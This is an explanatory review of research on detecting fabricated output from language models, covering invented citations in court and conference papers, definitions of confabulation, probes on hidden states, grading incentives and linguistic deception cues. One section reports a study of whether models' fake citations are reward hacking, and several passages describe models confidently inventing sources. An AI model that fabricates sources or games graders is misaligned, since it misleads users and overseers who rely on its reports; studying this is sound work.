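# Can fabricated output from language models be recognised by its traces? Writing style, references, repeated answers and internal states

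## What confabulation is, and what would count as a signature of it

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, write text one small piece at a time, picking each piece by how well it continues the text so far. Much of what they state about the world is true, but some of it is invented, such as a court case, a birthday, or a scientific paper complete with authors and page numbers. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though some prefer confabulation. If invented output differed measurably from true output, an editor or a judge could pick it out without checking every claim. Whether it does depends a good deal on what we count as an invention and what we can measure.

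In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted a paper that cites a nonexistent paper. The reference lists the title as "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", the authors as Zhipeng Zhang, Chang Liu, Shihan Wu and Yan Zhao, and the source as pages 1 to 5 of the 2023 proceedings of ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reproduces it among 100 invented references in 53 accepted NeurIPS papers, each of which got past three to five expert reviewers.

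An examiner could notice very little wrong with this reference without looking it up. Event cameras exist (they record changes in brightness instead of whole frames), researchers do apply transformers, the network design behind language models, to their output, and ICASSP publishes work of this sort at about this length. A few of the other 99 are easier to spot. One credits "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credits John Smith and Jane Doe. The reviewers let those through as well, so probably nobody was reading the bibliographies closely. GPTZero, a company best known for software that detects AI-written text, found all 100 without relying on their wording. It searched the web and scholarly databases for each reference, and people checked whatever the search could not find.

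A longer fabrication gives an examiner more to check. In June 2023 Judge Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, sanctioned two New York lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The citation for one of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, looks complete, with a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, the Eleventh Circuit and the year 2019. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the opinion itself, they handed in an excerpt, also written by ChatGPT, and the judge found "stylistic and reasoning flaws" in it that appeals courts do not generally commit. The case starts as Susan Varghese's suit over a death and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy is first under Chapter 7 and later, without explanation, under Chapter 13. The text stops before any conclusion. A careful lawyer could have become suspicious of that opinion without consulting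 a database. But a one-line citation is too short to contain such contradictions, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 was a far weaker writer than its successors.

### Hallucination, confabulation and lying

The word "hallucination" is so broad that it is hard to run a clean experiment on. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies it to fluent output that is factually wrong or that no external evidence supports. Its examples include the wrong capital for Saudi Arabia, an invented first traveller to Mars, an arithmetic mistake, and a failure to translate a sentence as the user asked. The word can even cover true statements, if a model adds a correct fact that is not in the document it was given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly, for "plausible yet incorrect statements". *What Hallucinations Have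 We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 35% used the word for a confident or plausible error, 40% for any factual error, 21% for a departure from a given document, and 4% for an answer that contradicts itself.

The term "confabulation" comes from clinical medicine. A patient with a damaged memory may fill a gap with a false account of last week, without intending to deceive. In language models, a confabulation is a specific claim that a model states without any sign of doubt, although it lacks the information to support it. An answer such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 2019" is therefore not a confabulation, even if the year is wrong.

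The last clause of the definition is hard to test. Nobody can inspect a model and list the facts it has information about, so experimenters nearly always check whether the output is wrong instead. That check counts a lucky guess as a correct answer, although the model had no information to base it on. It also groups popular misconceptions that the model learned from its training text with pure inventions, because both are errors.

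NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, defines confabulation as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and includes output that strays from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. This is roughly what most researchers mean by hallucination, so official usage does little to clarify the term. NIST also records a complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software. The same complaint applies to "confabulation", which was borrowed from descriptions of patients with brain damage.

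A lie and a confabulation can be worded identically, but a liar knows the truth and says something else. In the Avianca case, one of the lawyers, Peter LoDuca, signed a letter asking the court for more time because he was away on vacation. He later admitted at the hearing that he had not been away and had known this when he signed. ChatGPT, by contrast, had no real Varghese decision to hide. Models may also produce something closer to a lie. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sets aside cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, because the mechanism is different even though the symptom is similar.

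### The same word for different errors

The influential definition that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* adds a condition that the clinical sense lacks. A confabulation must be arbitrary as well as wrong, meaning that it depends on details that should not matter. Chatbots choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly answers G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS, and sometimes answers G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes in the same way every time because it learned a common misconception.

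Kim and colleagues define confabulation in almost the opposite way. They take a question that the model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and randomness settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". (The name comes from the old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.) They call the error confabulation only if every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt.

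So the sotorasib answer, the *Nature* paper's example of a confabulation, is not one for Kim and colleagues, since the model gets it right on some runs. The two definitions can still overlap, because Kim and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to give the same wrong answer each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn. If no rewording of the question ever produced the right date or an admission of doubt, this would be a confabulation under both definitions.

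A confabulation is unstable if its content changes when someone asks the same question again, and stable if it stays much the same however often someone repeats or rewords the question.

| On repeated asking | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary, some are right | confabulation | semantic illusion | unstable |
| Answers vary, none is right | confabulation | confabulation | unstable |
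| The same wrong answer every time | a different kind of error | confabulation | stable |

The difference matters because the most popular way to detect a fabrication is to ask the question again and see whether the answer changes, which cannot expose a fabricated answer that stays the same.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, study self-consistent errors, the closest match in the literature to stable confabulations. They take the model's single most likely answer, draw fifteen more with moderate randomness, and count an error as self-consistent only if all sixteen answers mean the same thing. A single differing answer rules an error out, so a fair number of nearly stable errors must be counted as unstable. They also keep the wording of the question fixed. Kim and colleagues vary the wording but do not check whether the wrong answers agree. Neither experiment counts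 exactly the stable confabulations, so comparing their figures requires some care.

The label also depends on the prompts. Kim and colleagues treat their count of confabulations as an upper bound because a further rewording can always turn up a right answer that earlier ones missed, although in their data the labels settle after about ten rewordings. Permission to express doubt has a much larger effect. On two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, confabulations made up 36% of the wrongly answered questions when the instructions asked only for an answer. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut the share to 4%, because a single admission of doubt under any of the conditions takes a question out of the category. At least in these models, much of what looked like firm false confidence arose because the instructions didn't offer the option of expressing doubt.

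### What a signature has to do

A signature of confabulation is a measurable property that separates a model's fabricated output from its true output of the same kind. The comparison has to stay within one model and one kind of task, so invented references should be compared with real references that the same model supplied, and wrong birthdays with right ones. If a test set instead takes its true sentences from an encyclopedia and its false ones from ChatGPT, a detector that has only learned to recognise ChatGPT's prose will get a near-perfect score, but it will also label ChatGPT's true sentences as false.

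This distinguishes a signature from an authorship fingerprint, which is a property of text that shows which person or model wrote it. Suppose a model supplies ten references in the same format, eight real and two invented. A perfect fingerprint would correctly mark all ten as machine-written, but it wouldn't show which two were invented. It would also miss an invented reference that a human author had retyped in the house style.

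A signature should also hold across topics and models. A property that identifies invented case law but fails on chemistry may be a feature of legal prose rather than of confabulation. Models differ in how they are organised internally, so for some kinds of evidence, holding across models can only mean that the same method works after it is retrained on each one.

Looking a reference up does not count as detecting a signature, because it checks the claim against the world and ignores the properties of the output. Where lookup is possible, it is usually the better method, as GPTZero's hundred finds suggest. But many claims cannot be looked up, such as a quotation from an interview or a result from unpublished data, and Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method for questions whose answers the people asking might not know.

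No known property perfectly separates fabricated items from true ones, so researchers need to measure how well a property separates them. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random fabricated item a higher suspicion score than a random true one. Suppose a detector scores three invented references 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The invented reference scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give true items higher suspicion scores than fabricated ones.

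AUROC measures how well a detector ranks items, but it doesn't set the threshold for flagging them. In this example, flagging everything above 0.55 catches two of the three fabricated references and flags no real ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one real reference. AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, which is the share of examined items that are fabricated. When fabrications are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

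### Who can see what

The signatures a person can use depend on what that person has access to. Someone reading a finished document has only the text, and can examine its wording, its level of confidence, and whether its details agree with one another. An editor who receives a manuscript is normally in this position, and does not know which model the author used or what the author typed into it.

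A user with access to the model can ask the same question again and compare the answers, or ask a different model. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles from three different universities, none with the right title or year. Any one of those answers would have seemed plausible on its own. Some services also return the probability that the model gave to each word. GPT-4 did not when Farquhar and colleagues worked with it, so they built a version of their measure, semantic entropy, that needs only the repeated answers. Semantic entropy measures how widely those answers are spread across different meanings.

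Only someone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes text, can examine its internal activity. That means the developer, or anyone if the developer has published the weights. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Nobody can tell whether a claim is true by looking at these numbers, so researchers collect the hidden states for many answers they have already marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. They then run the probe on answers that were not used to train it.

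A probe may learn patterns specific to one set of questions, so researchers also test it on new topics. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on self-consistent errors in SciQ, a collection of science questions. A probe trained on SciQ reached an AUROC of 0.79, and one trained on TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia, reached 0.73. Some of what the probe learned therefore transfers, though the two datasets are similar, since both are English quizzes. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same kind of decline when they moved a simpler probe to unfamiliar datasets.

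These levels of access correspond fairly well to the signals that Kim and colleagues compare: doubt expressed in words, consistency across answers, and internal states. The internal signals did best on errors that persist through every rewording. The levels overlap a little. Tan and colleagues also fed one model's answers into a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. An outsider with a suspect text and a freely downloadable model can do the same without access to the system that wrote the text.

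## How a model comes to produce a fabrication that looks real

Whether a fabrication leaves a trace depends on how the model produced it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot without web search for a paper on recognising objects with event cameras. From the millions of references in its training text, the model has thoroughly learned that a reference consists of a few names, a title, a venue, a year and page numbers. It has also learned which names, title words and venues are typical of research on event cameras. But any particular paper may have appeared in the training text only once or twice, so the model may have learned very little about who wrote it.

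A language model writes a reference from left to right. If it has learned the reference well, it assigns nearly all the probability to the right surname. Otherwise it spreads the probability over many surnames common in the field and still picks one, because the procedure for choosing the next word always returns a word. It then produces a title that suits the topic and the names, a venue that suits the title, and a page range that suits the venue. No step compares the finished line with a list of real papers. The model produces real references through the same steps, and the text doesn't show how concentrated the probabilities were.

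If this account is right, models should invent more where their training text is thinner. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and searched for the results in three scholarly databases. The share of references with no confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates somewhat overstate invention, since a spot check found that about a tenth of the unmatched references were real. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, by 19 percentage points overall. The account would lead us to expect this, because foundational papers appear in many more bibliographies than new ones.

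### Good prediction already implies errors

A model that predicts text well will produce fabrications even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala argued this for arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues later generalised the argument by comparing the task of generating true statements with that of judging whether a given statement is true.

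Half the items in a test are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are drawn evenly from a set E of plausible false statements. The model can serve as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and rejects the rest.

This classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it at least that often. If it rejects true statements that make up, say, a tenth of the training text, a well-calibrated model must devote at least a tenth of its own output to rejected statements. Each of those has a tiny probability and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that output is false. Both kinds of mistake therefore turn up as generated errors:

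error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text.

If a model has never seen a person's birthday, the best it can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one, and gets exactly half the test wrong. By the formula, the model's error rate is therefore at least 1 − 1/364. Its actual error rate, 364/365, is just above that.

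Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such facts are using a result from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model, which has had only next-word training, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It is more likely to be wrong about someone known only from an obituary than about Einstein. References are similar in that nobody can work out a page number from a title.

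This doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed table and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, but a finished assistant doesn't have to stay calibrated in that sense.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, could teach a model to decline when it lacks the facts. Kalai and colleagues blame much of post-training's failure to do this on how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so declining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way.

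On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, according to Kalai and colleagues. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Scoring by accuracy alone favours the older model, but deducting a point for each wrong answer would give it −51 per hundred questions, compared with −4 for the newer one.

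They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. The proposal doesn't show how far developers train towards such scores, but the behaviour of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that OpenAI was already giving some weight to errors.

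### How a familiar name releases an answer

A model that answers some questions and declines others needs an internal basis for choosing which to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary. Some features responded almost only to known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only to unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. The same features also responded to songs, with "Yellow Submarine" activating the one for known entities and "Turquoise Submarine" the one for unknown entities.

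To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the team artificially strengthened them while the chat version of the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-entity feature strengthened, the model declined nearly every time. With the known-entity feature strengthened, it declined slightly less often, and it invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. These interventions were about twice the size of the hidden state, so on their own they wouldn't show much about how the model normally works. But the team also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, which adds nothing artificial, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

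The features also influence recall. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to a later one, normally retrieve facts associated with a name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline questions by default. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active for questions in general, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines because it has no information about anyone of that name. Artificially activating the known-answer features makes it name a sport more or less at random.

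This arrangement goes wrong when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku confabulates by naming "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-name features are only weakly active here, but apparently enough to prevent a refusal. Strongly suppressing these features brings the refusal back.

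A model can recognise a name without having reliable facts about it, and the difference is measurable. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, recorded the internal activity of four Polish models before they began to answer. A simple statistic separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 even in the smallest model. Yet that model got all five answers right for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. (With more lenient marking, the counts are 6 and 33.) The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added invented honours, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented. A recognition signal evidently does not prevent fabrication unless training connects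 it to declining.

In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names. A model's internal states may contain very little about such a name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) translates hidden states of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, into words. Phi-2 answers confidently about both real scientists and invented names, but its hidden states differ. Real scientists' names yield associated facts, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, while invented names yield only fragments of names.

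*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), though, found that every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong answer was more famous than the right one. Each question had one right and one wrong scientist as candidates, and the wrong one was the more famous in 61% of the questions. One Claude setting was wrong on 17% of those questions and 34% of the others. Presumably a very famous name comes with enough facts to rule it out. The riskier names are probably those that are familiar enough to trigger an answer but have few facts attached.

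### What post-training and prompts add

If grading rewards guessing, post-training might make fabrication worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the more specific idea in its title. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks sourced, and a grader who never checks the sources cannot tell an answer that only looks sourced from one that is sourced.

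Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, split evenly among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known sources, a third about real but little-cited ones, and a third about sources that do not exist. Naboulsi tested twelve openly downloadable checkpoints (saved versions of models) from three model families, with four checkpoints per family covering the stages from base model to finished assistant. Software and an AI judge with web search then checked the citations in the answers.

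Changing only the prompt had the clearest effect. Asking for at least two academic citations raised the share of post-trained models' answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. In the base models the share fell from 9% to under 1%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The post-trained models' share was then 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. When the models were told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of all answers cited anything, compared with 68% for the plain question.

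Under the reward-hacking account, the rise from base model to assistant should also have been steepest for obscure sources. A model is unlikely to have memorised these, but an invented citation would still look good to a careless grader. The share rose from about 5% to 57% for obscure sources, but it rose about as steeply for well-known ones. With twelve checkpoints, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had predicted.

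Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints and repeated the analysis. The prompt effect in post-trained models hardly changed, with the fabrication rate rising from 35% to 75%. The analysis again found no concentration on obscure sources, this time with an 83% chance of detecting one if it existed, and the estimate leaned slightly the other way. One result from the original twelve checkpoints did not hold up. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B fabricated more when the prompt asked for citations (72%, up from 48%), and Naboulsi has no explanation for this.

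Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Imitation doesn't involve a reward for looking well sourced, so this timing fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation. The models may have learned to cite by imitating examples whose writers had real sources in front of them.

In a separate experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would favour the fabricating models. Naboulsi trained a simple judge on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. The judge had no information about whether a source existed. It chose the post-trained answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations. Naboulsi concludes that the judge rewarded almost only the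 number of citations.

Quantity clearly accounted for most of the effect, but the evidence that plausible-looking details added almost nothing is weak. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The judge chose the post-trained model's answer in 38 of the other 48.

Naboulsi's answer on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The study compares checkpoints and never changes the reward, so it can't show that the reward caused anything. Ordinary instruction-following would explain the main result just as well, because a model trained to comply will supply two citations when a user asks for two, even if it has none. The study also includes no closed commercial models.

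The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect. When the AI judge labelled a citation fabricated, the only human labeller, Naboulsi, agreed about 80% of the time. The checking software had also accepted many citations too readily, and before Naboulsi corrected for this, the rise was from 32% to 57%.

### The traces this should leave

A model that lacks a specific fact generates a likely one instead, so invented references should have more typical details than real ones, such as common surnames, a leading venue and a title made from the field's usual vocabulary. Many real references are typical too, so typical details are only limited evidence that a particular reference is invented.

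The parts of an invented reference will probably also fit together badly, because each part suits the text before it but may not belong to the same paper as the others. Naser notes that fabricated references often attach real authors to titles that nobody published. A specialist might notice that an author has never worked on the subject.

Asking a model the same question again should show how widely its probabilities were spread across possible answers. In Naser's data, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real. But if one wrong answer is much more likely than all the others, the model will keep repeating it. The ImageNet paper could well be such an answer when a model is asked about Karpathy.

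A model's internal states should show some sign of weak recall. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that, before the answer began, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature also responds to news text about undisclosed or unknown causes. Naboulsi trained a probe that could distinguish invented citations from real ones in a small model. Errors about familiar names are probably harder to detect. Brzezinka's statistics separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but were far worse at separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes.

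## Writing style: from the study of human deception to machine text

An editor with only a finished text can still study its wording. Forensic linguists do this to identify who wrote a disputed document, and psychologists do it to look for signs of lying. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models. Only the second is meant to detect falsehood, and psychologists developed it for people who know the truth and hide it.

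Identifying an author depends on habits that writers barely notice. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are so frequent and automatic that writers find it hard to disguise how they use them, as Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*. A standard measure, Burrows's Delta, calculates how many standard deviations each text's use of each common word is above or below the average. It then averages the gaps between two texts over all the words, and a small result suggests that the same person wrote both. Rarer habits can also help identify an author. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", connected the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings, because many people use any one of them but very few use all twelve.

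Language models also have stylistic habits, such as grammar that tends to be more uniform than that of human writers. Mikros had GPT-4o imitate literary authors and found that its imitations of an author clustered together but remained separable from the author's real texts. These traits are signs of authorship, and they appear as much in a model's true sentences as in its invented ones.

### Counting words in human lies

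For *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues collected 568 true and false texts from 287 students. In three of their five studies, students argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. In the fifth, half the students took a dollar bill from a book, and then all the students told an interrogator they had not taken it.

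A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count compared every word with a dictionary of more than 2,000 entries and calculated the share of words in each text that fell into each category. The program ignores context, so the "sad" in "I am not sad" counts towards negative emotion. The team dropped categories that depended on the topic, such as words about death or religion, and kept 29. Five of these helped predict lying in more than one analysis.

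| Words | Examples | Who used them more | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive words | but, except, without | truth-tellers | 0.54 |
| First-person singular | I, me, my | truth-tellers | 0.36 |
| Motion verbs | walk, move, go | liars | 0.20 |
| Third-person pronouns | she, their, them | truth-tellers | 0.16 |
| Negative emotion | hate, worthless | liars | 0.15 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.15 to about 0.54. So even the best of these cues is weak on its own. Results also vary widely between the studies being averaged. Truth-tellers used "I" far more than liars in the typed abortion essays (d = 0.85), but liars used it slightly more in the mock-theft study.

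To test whether the pattern held in new situations, the team fitted an equation to four of the five studies and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each study. The equations correctly classified 59%, 59% and 67% of the texts in the three abortion studies, but only 53% of the descriptions of friends and 48% of the theft interviews, which is no better than guessing. The average, weighted by the number of texts, is about 58%.

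The paper's main accuracy figures are higher, at 61% overall and 67% for the abortion texts, but the team fitted the equation behind them to the same texts it classified. Human readers judged only 52% of the abortion texts correctly, largely because they believed 71% of the false ones.

Larger reviews also find that cues are weak and inconsistent. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many had little or no connection with lying. The 12 estimates for self-references ranged from strongly negative (−0.91) to strongly positive (+0.86) and averaged almost exactly zero. Newman and colleagues object that the studies behind these estimates measured different things, since some counted words like "I" and others counted sentences with the speaker as subject. The objection is fair, but it also means that the cue depends heavily on how researchers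 count it.

Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), in *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, reviewed only studies that had used software, 44 in all, covering 79 cues. Liars showed more signs of mental effort, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words for sensations. These differences fit theory, but the overall effect was small. Individual studies can also find the opposite. In 242 transcripts of typed conversations, *On lying and being lied to* found that liars wrote more words than truth-tellers and used more sense words, such as "seeing" and "touching". Even the published effect sizes may be too large. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show how small studies and a preference for publishing positive results could have greatly inflated many of them.

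Classifiers that learn patterns from labelled examples detect deception better than fixed lists of cues. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues of 3,653 such models, which had an average accuracy of 74.4%. But these classifiers may also learn differences between the truthful and deceptive examples that have nothing to do with truth.

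### Which explanations could apply to a model

Psychologists have several explanations for these cues. Making up a convincing story takes mental effort, so liars tell simpler ones, with more plain actions and fewer distinctions marked by words such as "but" and "except". Liars may also feel guilty or want to avoid owning what they say, which would explain why they use more negative words and say "I" less often. They also have no memory of the event to draw on, so their accounts should lack the sensory detail and context of real experience.

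The explanations based on guilt and distancing require a writer who intends to deceive, but a model can confabulate without that intention. They would also be hard to test on most of the relevant text, because a reference list or a summary of a drug trial rarely contains the word "I".

The explanation based on mental effort also applies poorly to language models. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while avoiding it, whereas a model that lacks a fact has nothing to avoid. The model also does about the same amount of computation for each word of an invented reference as for each word of a real one. Some newer models reason at length before they answer, and may well reason longer about questions that are difficult for them, but the extra reasoning need not make the final answer simpler.

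Liars' lack of a real memory has a closer counterpart in language models. Since a model fills gaps with typical details, an invented passage might contain fewer surprises than a true one. DePaulo and colleagues similarly found that people's lies include fewer unusual details and fewer ordinary imperfections than their true accounts. The contrast is likely to be smaller in a model, because it hasn't experienced the events in its true statements either, and its prose is usually tidy whether or not the content is accurate. Counting details won't help much, because a model can supply an exact date or page number for a paper that doesn't exist.

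A model might also pick up a style associated with falsehood from the human text it learned from, which includes rumours, sales talk and fiction. A false answer might then sound like the kind of source that typically contains such falsehoods, even though the model isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Some evidence suggests that a detector built for human lies would work poorly on machine prose. Pfründer and colleagues trained a classifier on truthful and deceptive personal statements, and it labelled 78% of new ones correctly. They then asked people and Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta, to reword statements to flip the classifier's label without changing the meaning. Llama succeeded with 91% of the lies but only 4% of the truthful statements, whereas people succeeded with about half of each. Llama's rewording mostly shifted the classifier's output towards "truthful", whichever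 label it had been asked to produce.

People supplied the content of those statements, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would score a model's own fabrications. But it suggests that machine wording alone can make a lie look true to this sort of detector. An editor who used one to check a fabricated passage could easily be wrongly reassured.

### False answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT

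A direct test needs true and false answers from the same model. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) had four sizes of GPT-3, the model family that preceded ChatGPT, answer the questions in TruthfulQA in at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second model labelled each answer as truthful or not, and the team checked the labels on answers from Davinci, the largest version. They then measured 220 features of each answer, such as adjectives per sentence and variety of vocabulary, and trained a classifier on four fifths of the answers to pick out the truthful ones in the rest.

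The classifier reached 75.6% accuracy on Davinci's answers, well above anything Newman and colleagues achieved. But 642 of the 836 answers were wrong, so a detector that called every answer untruthful would have been right about 77% of the time.

| Version of GPT-3 | Accuracy of the style classifier | Accuracy of always answering "untruthful" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
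| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Davinci (largest) | 75.6% | 76.8% |

The right-hand column uses all the answers, so the shares in the test portion may differ slightly. The classifier came out ahead only for Curie, by about two percentage points, or about four of the roughly 165 answers in the test portion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance is a serious limitation and that their detector often tended to give a single label.

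That tendency probably also explains why a classifier trained on one size of GPT-3 worked almost as well on the others. They take this as a sign that the different sizes write in similar ways, but a classifier that labelled nearly every answer "untruthful" would transfer just as well, since most answers from every size were untruthful.

The team also trained classifiers on either TruthfulQA or OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on the other. Accuracy fell from 76% and 72% within each set to between 23% and 27% across them. Scores that far below 50% would be odd if the classifiers had simply lost their signal. They could be explained if one classifier nearly always answered "untruthful" and the other "truthful", and each was tested on a set where the opposite answer was usually right.

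The individual features don't offer much more. On TruthfulQA, the strongest was the variety of adjectives, which had a correlation of 0.114 with truthfulness. If all 220 features were unrelated to truthfulness and independent of each other, an experiment of this size would still produce a correlation that strong about a quarter of the time. On OpenBookQA, the strongest features were different. Varied vocabulary was correlated with truthful answers and numerals with untruthful ones, both at about 0.16. Numerals are an interesting candidate, because a model that invents a quantity has to write a number. But an editor couldn't use the pattern unless it also appeared beyond this one set of school science questions.

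TruthfulQA is also poorly suited to studying confabulation, because it measures how far models repeat falsehoods that people believe, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers will therefore be misconceptions it picked up from its training text, in whatever style they had there. A detector that recognised these answers might be responding to the style of common misconceptions rather than to signs of confabulation.

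Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, looked at a different trait, how much a text reads like a story. They argue that confabulation resembles the human habit of making sense of things by telling stories, and that this could make it useful as well as harmful. If the resemblance holds, false replies should read more like stories than true ones. To measure this, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories, then applied it to three sets of dialogue replies. Each reply's "narrativity" score was the classifier's estimate of the probability that it was a story.

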